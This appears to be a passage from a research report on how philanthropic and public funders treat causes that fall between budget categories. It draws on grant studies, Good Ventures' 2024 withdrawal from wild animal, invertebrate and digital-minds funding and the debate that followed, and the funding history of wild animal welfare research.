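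If proposals that span categories are penalised, better instructions for reviewers might help. *How qualitative criteria can improve the assessment process of interdisciplinary research proposals* suggests giving reviewers explicit measures for different aspects of interdisciplinarity, so that they share definitions and can reward those aspects openly. This could make a mixed proposal easier to judge, but funders would still have to decide whose budget should pay for it.

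### Researchers who do better over time

British data appear to show the opposite. Sun, Livan and colleagues (2021), in *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding*, examined 44,419 grants that the UK's seven research councils awarded between 2006 and 2018. They compared researchers funded by at least two councils with those funded by only one.

To make the comparison fair, the study matched 709 pairs of researchers whose records from 2006 to 2010 were similar in number and size of grants, project length, team size, publications, citations, and the funding rank of their institution. Over the next eight years, the cross-council researchers won an average of 0.23 more grants each than their matches. Their grants also ranked about 3 percentile points higher in value among grants from the same council and year. Both differences were statistically significant, but neither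 is large.

In a separate comparison of 958 pairs, cross-council researchers ranked more than 3 percentile points lower on citations to their papers. But Sun and colleagues counted citations for only five years after publication, and they note that interdisciplinary work often takes longer to gain recognition.

These results do not refute the Australian ones, because the British data contain no rejected proposals. Sun and colleagues accept that cross-council researchers might have more proposals rejected and make up for it by applying more often. Based on the Australian figures, a researcher who always submitted the most interdisciplinary proposals would need to submit about 40% more applications than a specialist to win as many grants.

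The study also classifies researchers rather than projects, so a biologist who wins one ordinary biology grant and one ordinary engineering grant counts as a cross-council researcher, even if neither project crossed a boundary. Everyone in that group had already won grants from two councils, so we can't learn much from the study about people who tried and failed. The result may partly reflect versatile researchers learning to write a different proposal for each council. An advocate for a cause that spans budgets could do the same, but some projects would lose their purpose if they were split to fit separate budgets.

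*Does interdisciplinarity pay off?* (Hindi, 2025), the University of Michigan's account of a 2025 paper by Sidney Xiang, Daniel Romero and Misha Teplitskiy, reports that drawing on knowledge from several fields was associated with success in journal publishing, while covering topics from several fields was not. If grants work similarly, a project that fits one funding category but borrows methods from other fields should fare better than one whose subject falls between categories. Most of the causes in this report fall between categories.

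### Companies and borrowers

Sociologists have studied the same question in markets. The best-known result comes from Ezra Zuckerman's 1999 paper *The Categorical Imperative*, which looked at American companies between 1985 and 1994. Stock analysts usually specialise by industry, and Zuckerman found that companies traded at a discount when the analysts who followed their industries did not cover them. Orphan causes seem to be in a very similar position.

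The finding has not held up well. Goldfarb and Yan (2021), in *Revisiting Zuckerman's (1999) categorical imperative*, tried to reproduce three sets of results and failed with two. Using data Zuckerman shared, they traced the mismatch to a coding error in the original and to differences between the sets of analyst data. They also found that the results were not robust when they tried a broad range of plausible assumptions and a later period. They concluded that the data give companies little reason to seek out specialist analysts. The theory could still be true, but Zuckerman's study should carry little weight in arguments about foundations.

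Better evidence comes from a website where people lend money to one another. In most markets it is hard to tell whether buyers dislike things that span categories or whether those things are worse, since a seller who does a bit of everything may do none of it well. In *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2014), Leung and Sharkey used a natural experiment, a change they did not arrange themselves. They matched similar cases and compared how outcomes changed in different groups over the same period. They found that spanning several categories could lower a listing's value even when its underlying quality was no different.

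This bears on the question that Bromham and colleagues could not settle, because it shows that people can mark something down for being hard to classify, even if it is just as good. It is less clear how strongly this applies to foundations. A lender browsing a website has little reason to study one loan closely, while a grantmaker may spend weeks on a proposal and can phone the applicant.

### The wrong pockets problem

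Public budgets can also leave good projects unfunded even when everyone understands them. In the "wrong pockets" problem, one department pays for a programme and another gets the benefit.

In an invented example, a housing department could spend £1 million on handrails and better lighting for older tenants. Fewer falls would save the department £300,000 in care costs and save hospitals £900,000. The public would come out £200,000 ahead, but the housing department would lose £700,000, so it has good reason to refuse. The arithmetic is the same as for the relative scores above, except that the department and the hospitals both count in pounds, so a finance ministry can add up the savings and order them to share the bill.

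Britain's research councils have had a similar problem and have tried to fix it. In a presentation for applicants, *Cross Research Council Responsive Mode pilot scheme* (2024), UKRI acknowledged that it is sometimes difficult to find a "home" council for a proposal. Two reviews, in 2016 and 2022, had identified a gap in its support for such work (UKRI, 2024).

UKRI responded by developing a separate fund in 2023, open only to proposals that crossed the boundaries of at least two councils. The fund had £65 million and supported 68 projects over two rounds, each with a full cost of between £200,000 and £1.2 million. UKRI says it targets ideas that the usual schemes did not routinely fund, or that people believed they did not fund. If applicants were only mistaken about what the usual schemes would fund, better publicity would help more than a new fund.

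UKRI's *Evaluation of the Cross-Research Council Responsive Mode (CRCRM) Pilot Scheme* (2026) concluded that the scheme had filled a gap and given a unique opportunity to research that UKRI's other mechanisms had not supported. But its survey of 650 participants suggests that the gap was narrower. 41% said that without the fund they would have reworked their proposal for another of UKRI's open competitions. Another 23% said they would have taken it to a different funder, and 20% to one of UKRI's strategic schemes.

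So most applicants thought they could seek funding elsewhere. This doesn't show that the scheme was unnecessary, because some would probably have been rejected and others might have had to cut the parts of their proposals that the new funder didn't value. UKRI also helped evaluate its own scheme, along with the consultancy Technopolis and a research group, the Innovation & Research Caucus, which announced the report in *UKRI publishes evaluation of the Cross Research Council Responsive Mode* (2026). The pilot has finished, and UKRI lists no future activity under it.

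The case only partly resembles the housing example. The survey and the evaluation's headline findings do not quantify what each council gained from the 68 projects, so they cannot show that any project was worth more to the councils jointly than to each one separately. Because a dedicated fund paid for the projects, the case also doesn't show how the councils should have split the cost. But the fund does show that a large funder thought the gap between its own budgets was serious enough to spend tens of millions of pounds on.

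### Which explanations carry over to philanthropy

Reviewers' unfamiliarity is the best-supported explanation for the penalty. Leung and Sharkey found a penalty where quality did not differ, Oxley saw reviewers make partial judgements, and the penalty was absent at COST, where reviewers are matched to the subject. A grantmaker who specialises in malaria or chicken farming may well undervalue a proposal about wild birds for the same reason. The Australian figures suggest that the effect of unfamiliarity is modest on its own. But they come from a programme open to every discipline, whereas a foundation may have no programme that accepts the proposal at all.

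The evidence for split benefits is weaker. The housing example shows how they can block a good project, and UKRI's experience makes it plausible that they sometimes do. But none of these studies measured a project's value to each budget and checked whether the total was high enough to justify funding it. None tested whether small fields fail because they cannot justify a specialist's salary, or whether programmes withhold funding in the hope that another will pay.

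None of this is evidence about moral disagreement. A chemist who rejects a biology proposal may find it dull or badly designed, but does not usually think that discoveries in biology are worthless. Lenders share the goal of getting their money back. But a funder that gives shrimp no moral weight will see no value in a shrimp project, however well its staff understand it. The same is true of a funder that understands an argument about suffering in the far future but rejects its ethics.

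The two explanations call for different remedies, and a funder's history can help to tell them apart. If unfamiliarity is the main obstacle, support for a cause should grow once the funder employs someone who knows the field. If the funder withdraws despite having such a person, it probably does so because of its values, its judgement of the results, or concern about being associated with the work.

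## Why did the largest funder leave these causes in 2024?

Open Philanthropy had already funded work on wild animals and invertebrates when its main backer decided to leave both fields in 2024. Its staff knew the work, so unfamiliarity can't have been the main obstacle. The people involved also argued publicly about their reasons, which is rare for a large donor and lets us compare several explanations.

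### What Good Ventures announced

In June 2024 Good Ventures wrote that it would exit a handful of sub-causes that together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. It would also, by default, enter no new causes in the near term. The sub-causes made up less than 10% of any one focus area, and it was not closing any whole programme. It generally planned to keep increasing its giving elsewhere.

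Good Ventures said it left because it was overstretched. Tuna and Moskovitz want to give away their fortune within their lifetimes, so spending had to rise quickly, and over a couple of years the foundation had added many new areas and strategies. Each one took time and energy from its leaders that its plans had not adequately allowed for. It now wanted a more manageable number of strategies, ones its leaders felt "more bought in" on. Good Ventures added that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good. It also said that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision.

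Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), shared the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum on 14 June as *An update from Good Ventures*. Berger apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise and called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk. The post's only example of a cause that Good Ventures did not plan to fund was research on whether digital minds (AI systems that may be conscious or matter morally) could be moral patients. Open Philanthropy's staff had been interested in exploring this as a new focus area. On the official account, the funder declined to enter digital minds rather than leaving it, as it did the animal causes.

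### Who compiled the list of causes

Neither organisation published a list of the sub-causes, as the opening post of a forum thread noted later that year (*Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift*). Outsiders' information comes from grantees and commenters. One commenter below Berger's post named wild animal welfare, all invertebrate welfare (including farmed shrimp), digital minds and gene editing, and thought the list was close to complete for animals, but knew less about other fields.

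Grantees confirmed that Good Ventures was leaving some animal causes. Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that conducts and funds research on wild animal welfare, wrote that Good Ventures was requiring Open Philanthropy to phase out its support for the field. In the thread about lost funding, Rethink Priorities reported that Good Ventures had left farmed invertebrates and wild animals. For digital minds, it offered only a speculative estimate that the change had cost it significant funding.

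Some groups in the same thread lost funding for other reasons. Leaf, which works with high-school students, attributed part of its shortfall to an Open Philanthropy policy against funding community-building aimed at minors.

The overall farm animal budget did not fall. According to a reply in the comments on Berger's post, money from the dropped farm animal strategies would go to other strategies in the same programme. Good Ventures was also leaving or declining to enter some causes related to AI.

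### The animal causes already had a budget

Before June 2024, the farm animal programme had funded work on animals at the edge of its remit, and Open Philanthropy apparently wanted to continue. Wild Animal Initiative wrote that multiple sources had assured it that Open Philanthropy still considered the group's work effective and its cause important. The sources may have been softening bad news, but their account fits Good Ventures' own statement about who made the decision.

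So the animal causes lost their money because the donor overruled a programme that had taken them on, at least in part, and not because nobody had a budget for them. A secure budget of their own might still have protected them. Good Ventures dropped no whole programme, and a cause is easier to drop when it is a small line in someone else's budget.

Partial counting doesn't explain the exits well either. The farm animal programme may have ignored the long-term value of research on wild animals, but it had funded that research anyway. Work on farmed shrimps falls almost entirely within one worldview, so partial counting hardly applies to it.

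With the programme's total unchanged, leaving was also fairly cheap by the programme's own measure. Suppose the dropped projects took 10% of its money and had an average relative score of 1.5, while their replacements score 1. The programme loses the equivalent of 5% of its budget:

10% × (1.5 − 1) = 5%.

These figures are invented, but they show why a donor could drop work without thinking it worthless. If continuing had other drawbacks for the donor, they did not have to be very large to outweigh a loss of this size.

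### Conviction and attention

Moskovitz described those other burdens in a long exchange below Berger's post. He wrote that energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence were all more limited than capital. He said he spent some energy on nearly every cause the foundation backed, and found this harder when he lacked conviction.

He gave insects as an example. Funding insect welfare meant giving up the chance to help chickens, cows or pigs, and he was not persuaded that this was a good trade. He had thought about it for a long time and believed he could still be convinced, but he would much prefer that someone who felt strongly about insects "take the wheel". The sums were small but growing, and the farm animal programme kept adding small areas like this one.

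This is a doubt about the cause itself, so reorganising the budgets would not remove it. It is also a fairly mild doubt, and philanthropists often fund things they are unsure about. Moskovitz said the foundation had cut work where conviction was low and the potential for pain was high. Stressful work could continue if he believed in it. He was anxious about possible retribution for the foundation's involvement in national politics, for example, but said he had the conviction to bear it.

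The break-even calculation for hiring a specialist also applies here, with the donor's attention and worry in place of the salary. Doubt makes a donor rate a field lower relative to others, and controversy makes the field take up more attention, so the first fields a donor drops are small ones that are both doubtful and controversial. This is an interpretation of Moskovitz's comments, and he gave no numbers.

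Some readers doubted that limited attention was the real reason. One asked why research on digital minds would take more of the donors' time than technical work on AI safety, and suspected that the phrase was a euphemism for not being persuaded. Good Ventures' statement gives this some support, since it mentioned being bought in as well as time. Wild Animal Initiative had also heard that the board wanted to concentrate on causes it had worked on for longer and believed in more. But both explanations can be true if, as Moskovitz wrote, weak conviction makes the attention a burden.

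Another commenter asked why the donors, who had successfully delegated the choice of grants to Open Philanthropy, couldn't also delegate the burden of answering for those grants. Moskovitz's comments elsewhere in the exchange suggest an answer. The foundation had first tried to remove problem grants with a "scalpel", but he could not predict well enough which grants he would later regret. He had disagreed with the outcomes too often to trust grantees by default, and he wrote that he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either.

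That is a problem between a donor and an adviser, and it could affect any cause, even one that fits neatly into a bucket. Staff apply the bars for the buckets described so far, but the donors whose money it is can apply a further test.

### Was it about reputation?

The most persistent critic was Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong. Lightcone was among the groups that could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy, so Habryka had a direct interest in the dispute. He guessed that the donors cared a lot about their public reputation and worried about work that was "weird" in ways that might cause them more problems.

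Moskovitz at first agreed with part of this, but he withdrew the statement, which used digital minds as an example, because readers misunderstood what he was affirming. He later wrote that he had not meant to argue against work on digital minds, and that he explicitly saw digital minds as within the circle of moral concern. He still thought a different funder would reduce the downsides he had in mind. He added that the work was cheap at this stage and that AI safety already kept Good Ventures more than fully occupied.

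He also objected repeatedly to the phrase "PR risk", which he thought too narrow. One of his concerns was responsibility. He did not want to learn that he had paid to give a platform to somebody he loathed, which would presumably bother him even if no journalist noticed.

Another of Moskovitz's examples shows that reputation still played a part. In 2019 the foundation made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin. Many people in the city associated him with Boudin anyway, and a public clarification helped only a little.

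A commenter suggested that Good Ventures could endow an independent organisation to fund strange causes, and then truthfully say that it did not choose what was funded. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team told him it was naive to expect critics to accept that excuse. He came to agree, though he did not rule out returning to the idea in some years.

Habryka replied that he would be very surprised if digital minds research damaged anyone's reputation in a way that mattered. He also thought a movement that ignored the moral value of the minds it hoped to control had lost its way. Another commenter disagreed about the reputational risk, because even well-educated friends found it strange to spend money on the welfare of future AI minds. Neither had systematic evidence about that risk.

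Habryka also argued that the policy was more a blacklist of certain methods, associations and conclusions than a shorter list of priorities. Lightcone was excluded even though it worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures considered a priority. Moskovitz largely accepted this description. He said he could not know all the grantees, so he had needed broad rules, and he preferred to miss some worthwhile grants rather than stay responsible for a community he no longer wanted to support.

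They also disagreed about the effect on other donors. Habryka believed that open inquiry into odd questions, including the suffering of wild animals and invertebrates, had helped attract donors such as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Moskovitz found it implausible that such people would have stayed away without Open Philanthropy. He had seen the movement become less appealing to other funders as it took on more causes, and believed the two were related.

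One commenter checked the reputation theory against press coverage and found that most of the negative stories concerned AI risk or the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been another large donor to the movement. Good Ventures kept funding AI safety, while the causes it dropped had attracted little bad press. This counts against the idea that the donors simply abandoned whatever brought bad press. It fits the combined explanation better, since they seem to have tolerated bad press for work they strongly believed in. They could also have worried about future coverage of the causes they dropped, which past articles can't show.

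Habryka later went further in a podcast interview, which TimothyTelleenLawton (2025) summarised in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*. He said that Moskovitz's growing concern about reputation, from around mid-2023 or early 2024, had severely restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. By his account, a project with little reputational risk still could not be funded unless the low risk was obvious.

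If Habryka is right, the effect resembles a strictest-bar rule, because a project that satisfies its own bucket can still fail a second test unrelated to that bucket's worldview. Strange causes would often fail this test, whether or not they straddled buckets. Habryka is a disappointed grantee, so his claim needs some caution. But in 2024 Moskovitz had deferred to Habryka's reading of the staff's feelings and accepted that his own decisions were having a chilling effect. He said he had not intended this and would try to reduce it.

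In the thread about lost funding, one participant thought that Open Philanthropy avoided groups with right-wing associations, and another replied that this was false. A third pointed to past grants to the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian roots, and to a 2021 grant to a criminal justice centre at the American Conservative Union. The 2021 grant is weak evidence of policy after 2024, and Good Ventures' next change of course suggests that there had been some restriction.

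### The reopening in October 2025

By early 2025, how Open Philanthropy divided its funding between causes was no longer a good guide to what its leaders would have recommended without constraints. In its review of 2024, it reported that donors other than Good Ventures had supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed that year. These donors had their own preferences, so their dollars shouldn't be treated as interchangeable.

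On 1 October 2025, less than 16 months after the original announcement, Berger wrote that Good Ventures was again open to supporting digital minds work that Open Philanthropy recommended. Open Philanthropy was "still figuring out where that work should slot in", and had not decided whether to invite public applications. For now, Good Ventures would also consider, case by case, a wider range of grants in right-of-centre AI policy and a couple of smaller areas. Berger did not think this was a huge change in practice, because other donors could already pay for promising work that did not suit Good Ventures.

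The update did not mention wild animals or invertebrates, or explain why Good Ventures had changed its position on digital minds. The donors may have become more convinced, they may have had more time, or the subject may have seemed less odd as AI advanced. Moskovitz's earlier comments fit all three explanations.

Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving the following month, has apparently not announced a permanent place for the work since. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) discusses AI at length and mentions two newly launched funds, but neither is for digital minds. A later job advertisement, *Program Officer / Senior Program Officer, Health Aid Transition*, names seven current funds. None is specifically for digital minds, though Navigating Transformative Artificial Intelligence or Farm Animal Welfare might conceivably take on the subject. This is weak evidence, because the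 list ends with "and more" and a fund can support work that its name does not mention. In 2026, Longview Philanthropy issued the public call for proposals that Open Philanthropy had only considered.

Coefficient Giving no longer seems to refuse causes just because they are odd. Asked about shrimp welfare in an interview with Ben Smith (2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*), Berger called weirdness "a cost", but also said that philanthropy was well suited to causes with a strong ethical argument and no majority behind them. This makes reputation one consideration among several, which is milder than the rule Habryka described.

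Straddling explains more about digital minds than about the animal causes, although it did not cause the first refusal. In 2024 the rule against new causes was enough to keep the field out. Such a rule most hurts causes that fit no existing programme, because their supporters can't easily present them as more of what a programme already does. By October 2025 the staff were interested and the donors were willing, but the work still didn't fit any programme. Low conviction, scarce attention and fear for reputation could all have delayed the donors' consent, but they don't explain why the work was hard to place once the donors had agreed.

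One sentence in a forum comment is limited evidence, since any organisation needs time to assign new work and may make grants before settling who is responsible for them. But by mid-2026 Coefficient Giving was growing rapidly and had apparently still not said publicly who was responsible for digital minds. Berger wrote in his letter that nearly every fund had a larger budget in 2026, which should make it easier to find room for a new subject. He also wrote that some "zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds" remained, so a programme that takes on digital minds may still have to give up something it already values.

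## What happened to the funding of wild animal welfare?

Digital minds had no obvious place at Open Philanthropy even after its donors were willing to fund the work, but wild animal welfare had one for several years because the farm animal team paid for it. Its history gives some idea of how a cause that straddles program areas fares on a budget meant for something else.

### What each kind of funder would ask

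Rethink Priorities' *A landscape analysis of wild animal welfare* profiles five organisations in the field. Unlike most wildlife groups, these organisations take natural harms as seriously as harm caused by people, so they don't assume that animals do well as long as people leave their habitat alone.

The analysis lists three things people would need before they could help wild animals on a large scale: a valid way to measure the animals' welfare and predict what will change it, technology that works without serious side effects, and the consent of governments and others who could block the work. Most of the field concentrates on measurement and tries to found an academic science, sometimes called welfare biology, that would do the research. The cause concerns animals but not farming, and most of its money goes to scientists in the hope that animals will benefit later.

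A funder of farm animal campaigns would ask how many animals its money will help, and how soon. Animal Charity Evaluators (2025), which recommends animal charities to donors, tried to estimate this in its review *Wild Animal Initiative* but could not produce a reliable figure. It could estimate only the charity's output per $1 million: about seven completed research projects, six peer-reviewed papers, one newly validated measure of welfare and 50 new members for its network of researchers. These outputs are hard to compare with the number of hens a campaign gets out of cages.

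A science funder would know how to judge the papers, but might not see why rats and insects should take priority over the species that raise the most interesting questions. A long-term funder would ask whether the work changes how a much later civilisation treats wild animals. The field has less to offer such a funder, because its plans look ahead only a decade or two.

Conservation funders have far more money than funders of wild animal welfare. According to Mongabay's *Bezos Earth Fund and partners pledge $500m for threatened species recovery* (2026), nine organisations pledged more than $500 million over five years to rescue threatened plants and animals. That is about $100 million a year, or 24 times Wild Animal Initiative's target budget for 2026. But these funders would ask whether a project saves a species or an ecosystem, and a project can do that while making many individual animals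 worse off.

Rats on islands, for example, threaten rare birds, so a conservation funder may want to eliminate them, and poison can do that. But the usual poisons stop blood from clotting and cause intense, prolonged suffering, so a welfare funder would object. Contraception for rats might satisfy both funders.

*Funding priorities for Wild Animal Initiative in 2026*, the charity's appeal from late 2025, proposes a competition for research on rodent contraception. The charity sought $240,000 for an opening meeting on a remote island, such as one of the Galápagos, because its partner, Conservation X Labs, had found that exotic locations help to attract large donors. The competition would need another $1 million to $3 million, which the charity hopes to raise mostly from pesticide producers, island conservation funders and regions that want fewer city rats.

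Animal Charity Evaluators reports that New York University won mainstream money for a project this way, by stressing its benefits for the environment and human health. The risk is that such money pulls the field towards what other funders already value. Most wildlife research is on rare or charismatic animals, whereas Wild Animal Initiative wants to help the most numerous ones.

### A budget meant for farm animals

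Wild Animal Initiative formed in 2019 through a merger of two smaller groups. In March of that year, EA Funds gave it a grant to study ways of helping wild animals. Open Philanthropy also made its first grant in the field that year.

The table lists the main grants with published amounts. Most figures come from the funders' pages, including two payout reports by EA Funds. The $6 million total comes from Wild Animal Initiative, and the last two rows are plans it described in late 2024.

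| Period | Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Wild Animal Initiative | $3.5 million over two years |
| March–April 2022 | EA Funds | Wild Animal Initiative | $400,000 |
| March–April 2022 | EA Funds | Rethink Priorities (wild animals and invertebrates) | $250,000 |
| July 2023 – June 2026 | Open Philanthropy | Wild Animal Initiative | $6 million |
| July 2024 | Open Philanthropy | New York University | $200,000 |
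| July–December 2025 | EA Funds | Rethink Priorities (shrimps, other invertebrates and wild animals) | $214,678 |
| September 2025 – December 2026 | The Navigation Fund | New York University | About $200,000 a year |
| July–December 2026 | The Navigation Fund | Wild Animal Initiative | About $1 million |

The 2021 grant changed the scale of the field. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Outputs of Program 1* (2021) shows that $3.07 million of it, or 88%, was for Wild Animal Initiative to pass on to academic researchers. Open Philanthropy stated that its farm animal welfare team had recommended the grant. Its *Wild Animal Initiative Academic Field Building* shows that the same team recommended a further $2.5 million for research grants and fellowships, which was presumably part of the $6 million.

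New York University's Wild Animal Welfare Program opened in late 2022 with Open Philanthropy's support. Open Philanthropy filed its 2024 award to the program under Farm Animal Welfare, and its *New York University Wild Animal Welfare Program 2024* describes the award as an "exit grant". Good Ventures dates the grant to July 2024, the month after Good Ventures announced that it was leaving some causes. The heading in the grants list therefore shows which team's budget paid for the work. It does not mean that the funder had confused the two subjects, much less that it was adopting wild animal welfare as a cause.

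Sources disagree about how much Wild Animal Initiative spent in 2023. Rethink Priorities puts its spending at about $1.8 million in 2022 and $2.3 million in 2023, but a forum commenter cited $4.41 million for 2023. Longterm Wiki's *Wild Animal Initiative Inc*, which summarises the charity's tax filings, gives expenses of about $3.35 million for 2024. The commenter's figure therefore looks too high for ordinary spending, though it may include research grants the charity had promised but not yet paid. The charity budgeted $3.77 million for 2025 and set a target of $4.1 million for 2026.

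### The Navigation Fund's rescue

When Good Ventures decided to concentrate on fewer causes in 2024, Open Philanthropy was giving Wild Animal Initiative about $2 million a year, roughly half the charity's budget. Open Philanthropy promised to pay out the existing grant until 30 June 2026 but would make no new ones. The field also lost expected growth. According to *Wild Animal Initiative has urgent need for more funding*, the charity had thought Open Philanthropy would give more to New York University and fund new projects, perhaps including a field trial of fertility control for city rats.

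Late in 2024, The Navigation Fund, a foundation launched the year before, made a non-binding commitment to support all the regular grantees that Open Philanthropy's farm animal team could no longer fund. The commitment ran until the end of 2026, which for Wild Animal Initiative meant six more months of funding at the old rate. It also covered work on farmed invertebrates, including Rethink Priorities' work on insects. It did not cover work on digital minds, because the farm animal team had never funded it.

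The Navigation Fund did not publish a list of the groups it was rescuing. According to one forum comment, at least one charity thought being listed would hurt its reputation.

The money now came from a different donor but the same kind of budget. The Navigation Fund's *Advancing bold solutions to the world's most urgent problems* lists farm animal welfare among its causes but does not mention wild animals. Wild Animal Initiative noted that wild animals had not been a priority for the foundation before, and took its clearly defined farm animal priorities as a sign that it was wary of adding more. The foundation could afford to continue the funding. Grantable's *Navigation Charitable Fund* gives its assets in 2024 as about $1.29 billion, more than a thousand times what it planned to give Wild Animal Initiative.

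The foundation planned to decide in late 2026 whether to continue funding through 2027, and then to decide again each year. By early December 2026, it had apparently announced no decision for any of the fields it covered, and Coefficient Giving had apparently not resumed funding wild animal welfare. In 2024, Wild Animal Initiative guessed that support would probably last through 2027 but probably not through 2028.

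A refusal would affect some grantees more than others. Animal Charity Evaluators reported that Wild Animal Initiative held reserves of over 230% of a year's spending at the end of 2024, so it could probably manage without The Navigation Fund for a while, although some of that money may already have been promised to particular projects. New York University's programme looks more exposed, because the promised $200,000 a year is roughly equal to Rethink Priorities' estimate of its entire annual budget. For farmed invertebrates, Rethink Priorities had support for its insect work through 2026, but said in 2024 that its other invertebrate projects lacked secure funding.

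So far Wild Animal Initiative has avoided the cuts it feared. In late 2024 it thought it would probably have to cut spending from about $4 million a year to $2.4 million. Its budgets for 2025 and 2026 were much higher than that, and by late 2025 it was only $267,000 short of its 2026 target. But Open Philanthropy's money lasted until the middle of 2026, so 2027 will be the first full year without it.

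### Did the farm animal budget help or harm the field?

Open Philanthropy's support certainly helped the field to start. Luke Hecht of Wild Animal Initiative writes in *WAI is starting phase 3 of field building* (2026) that this support, which began in 2021, made the charity's grants programme possible. The prospect of a grant led hundreds of researchers to write proposals about wild animal welfare, including many whom the charity could not afford to fund. By late 2025 the charity had supported 84 research teams, and Hecht's colleague Cat Kerr reported 401 expressions of interest in a more recent call for proposals. A budget reserved for wild animals might have achieved as much, but no large funder was offering one.

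Hecht says that wild animal welfare science still depends almost entirely on Wild Animal Initiative for money, and for several years that charity got about half its money from Open Philanthropy. A change of mind at Open Philanthropy could therefore affect the funding of laboratories that had never dealt with it.

The early money may also have delayed the charity's search for other sources. It received its first grants from foundations outside effective altruism only in 2025. That year, its science director wrote that without donors from effective altruism, the charity would probably have tried to diversify its funding first. The director thought this would have been much slower and less likely to succeed, so the charity may still have made the right choice.

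However, some of this exposure had little to do with borrowing a budget. Any charity that gets half its income from one donor is vulnerable, even if the donor has a budget named after the charity's cause. Being part of the farm animal portfolio also helped when the money stopped, because The Navigation Fund took over that portfolio's abandoned grantees as a group. Animal Ethics and the wild animal programme at Rethink Priorities got nothing from the commitment, because Open Philanthropy had not been funding their work on wild animals.

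A fund reserved for wild animals might protect their funding better than a general animal fund. Tristan Katz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Five Wild Animal Welfare Organizations estimate $3-8M in room for additional funding* that general animal funds tend to attract donors who prefer farm animals and can change strategy in any year. Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund, for example, has no separate fund for wild animals. A dedicated fund could also find small groups that most donors have never heard of.

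Katz and colleagues also give reasons against creating a new fund. It would need staff, who are scarce in such a small field, and existing funds might be able to cover the whole funding gap. Other funders might assume the new fund had taken care of the problem and give less, leaving the field worse off.

The size of the funding gap is uncertain. Five organisations estimated that together they could use an extra $3.16 million to $8.23 million in 2027. They counted only activities that had no likely funding and in which each extra dollar would do at least 75% as much good as in their best current programme. But each organisation supplied its own figures and had an obvious reason to overestimate, and two others declined to take part.

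Even the lower figure would exceed the break-even point in the earlier example of a specialist's salary. But that example was based on projects that are better than the usual grants, and critics doubt that these projects are better.

### Is the problem that nobody knows how to help?

Perhaps funders stay away because wild animal welfare is not tractable, meaning that extra money buys little progress. Katz and colleagues accept that tractability "remains a significant challenge". There are vast numbers of wild animals, and people know little about what would improve their lives.

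A commenter on Wild Animal Initiative's 2024 appeal doubted the charity's whole strategy, arguing that people rarely listen to academics, that many papers do not replicate, and that it could take decades and tens of millions of dollars to find out whether the plan works. The commenter added that in the time the charity had published between 4 and 12 papers, another organisation had helped to start about 30 charities. Someone replied that this comparison left out the charity's main activity, which is giving grants to other researchers. They also argued that farm animal groups depend on academic science too, because without it nobody would know whether a reform to shrimp farming helps shrimps.

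The complaint was sharper by 2026, when a commenter on Hecht's post wrote that after seven years and many millions of dollars the charity could not point to any animals it had helped. Hecht had acknowledged that most of the funded projects had not yet published results and that too few built on one another. A former employee asked why the same objection did not apply to cultivated meat, which is grown from cells and has also received millions of dollars without replacing much farming. The commenter answered that cultivated meat exists, so people can track its cost and the scale of production. The distinction is fair, because wild animal researchers often cannot yet say what product their work will eventually lead to.

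The former employee suggested that three to five years of research might show whether it is good on balance to stop birds from flying into windows. Rodent contraception might be ready for wide use in five to eight years, and some form of wildlife vaccination within ten. These are one researcher's hopes, and so far trials of existing rodent contraceptives have repeatedly failed to show that they work in the field.

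The former employee also argued that ignorance about wild animals is a problem for other animal charities. If people eat less meat, farmland changes, which affects huge numbers of wild animals in ways nobody can predict. Someone who gives those animals a lot of weight can't know whether a farm animal campaign does good overall without the research that critics call intractable. But the same uncertainty applies to rat contraception, which might affect insects and other small animals more than it affects the rats. The argument is also unlikely to persuade the 2024 critic, who did not accept that effects on wild animals outweigh everything else.

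The science director's reply in 2025 was more useful to a sceptical donor because it set a test. The field would count as self-sustaining once it had at least two of a regular conference, a journal and a professional society, and got most of its money from sources other than Wild Animal Initiative. The director thought this would take about five years at $5 million a year or ten years at $3 million, a total of $25 million to $30 million. Meeting the test would prove that the science exists, but not that any animal is better off.

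Some people in the field are now trying to help animals sooner. EA Forum's *The Center for Wild Animal Welfare* (2026) describes a new group that works on policies on city buildings and infrastructure, fertility control, and pesticides.

Donations from individuals give some support to the tractability explanation. Individual donors don't have to fit their giving into budget categories, and Animal Charity Evaluators has recommended Wild Animal Initiative every year since 2020. If budget categories were the only obstacle, these donors could have made up much of the shortfall. Yet the charity raised only $1.7 million from sources other than Open Philanthropy in 2022 and $1.3 million in 2023, a fall due mostly to a delayed grant. Doubts about progress probably deterred some donors, and others may never have heard of the cause.

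But tractability does not easily explain the events of 2024. Open Philanthropy already knew that the research was slow when it committed $6 million the year before, and its staff apparently still rated the work highly. Whether research seems slow also depends on whose budget it comes from. Ten years is a long wait for a team that compares every grant with cage-free campaigns, but normal for a funder of basic science. A successful field trial of rat contraception would make the cause easier to fund on either explanation, since the farm animal team could count the animals affected and conservation funders would have a reason to pay.

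## What happened to the funding of invertebrate welfare?

Farmed shrimps and insects fit a farm animal budget better than wild animals do, but it is uncertain whether they can suffer, and how much. The answer matters because there are so many of them. Farms slaughter about 440 billion shrimps a year, according to Farmed Animal Funders' *Beneath the Surface*.

### How the uncertainties multiply

Rethink Priorities tried to quantify this doubt in its Moral Weight Project, which ran from 2021 to 2022. It estimated each species' welfare range, the gap between the best and worst an animal can feel at a given time, relative to the same gap in humans. The researchers assumed that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally in any species. They searched the literature for evidence of over 90 traits in 11 farmed species and used several models to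 turn the results into welfare ranges. They then multiplied each range by the probability that the species is sentient, meaning it can have such experiences at all.

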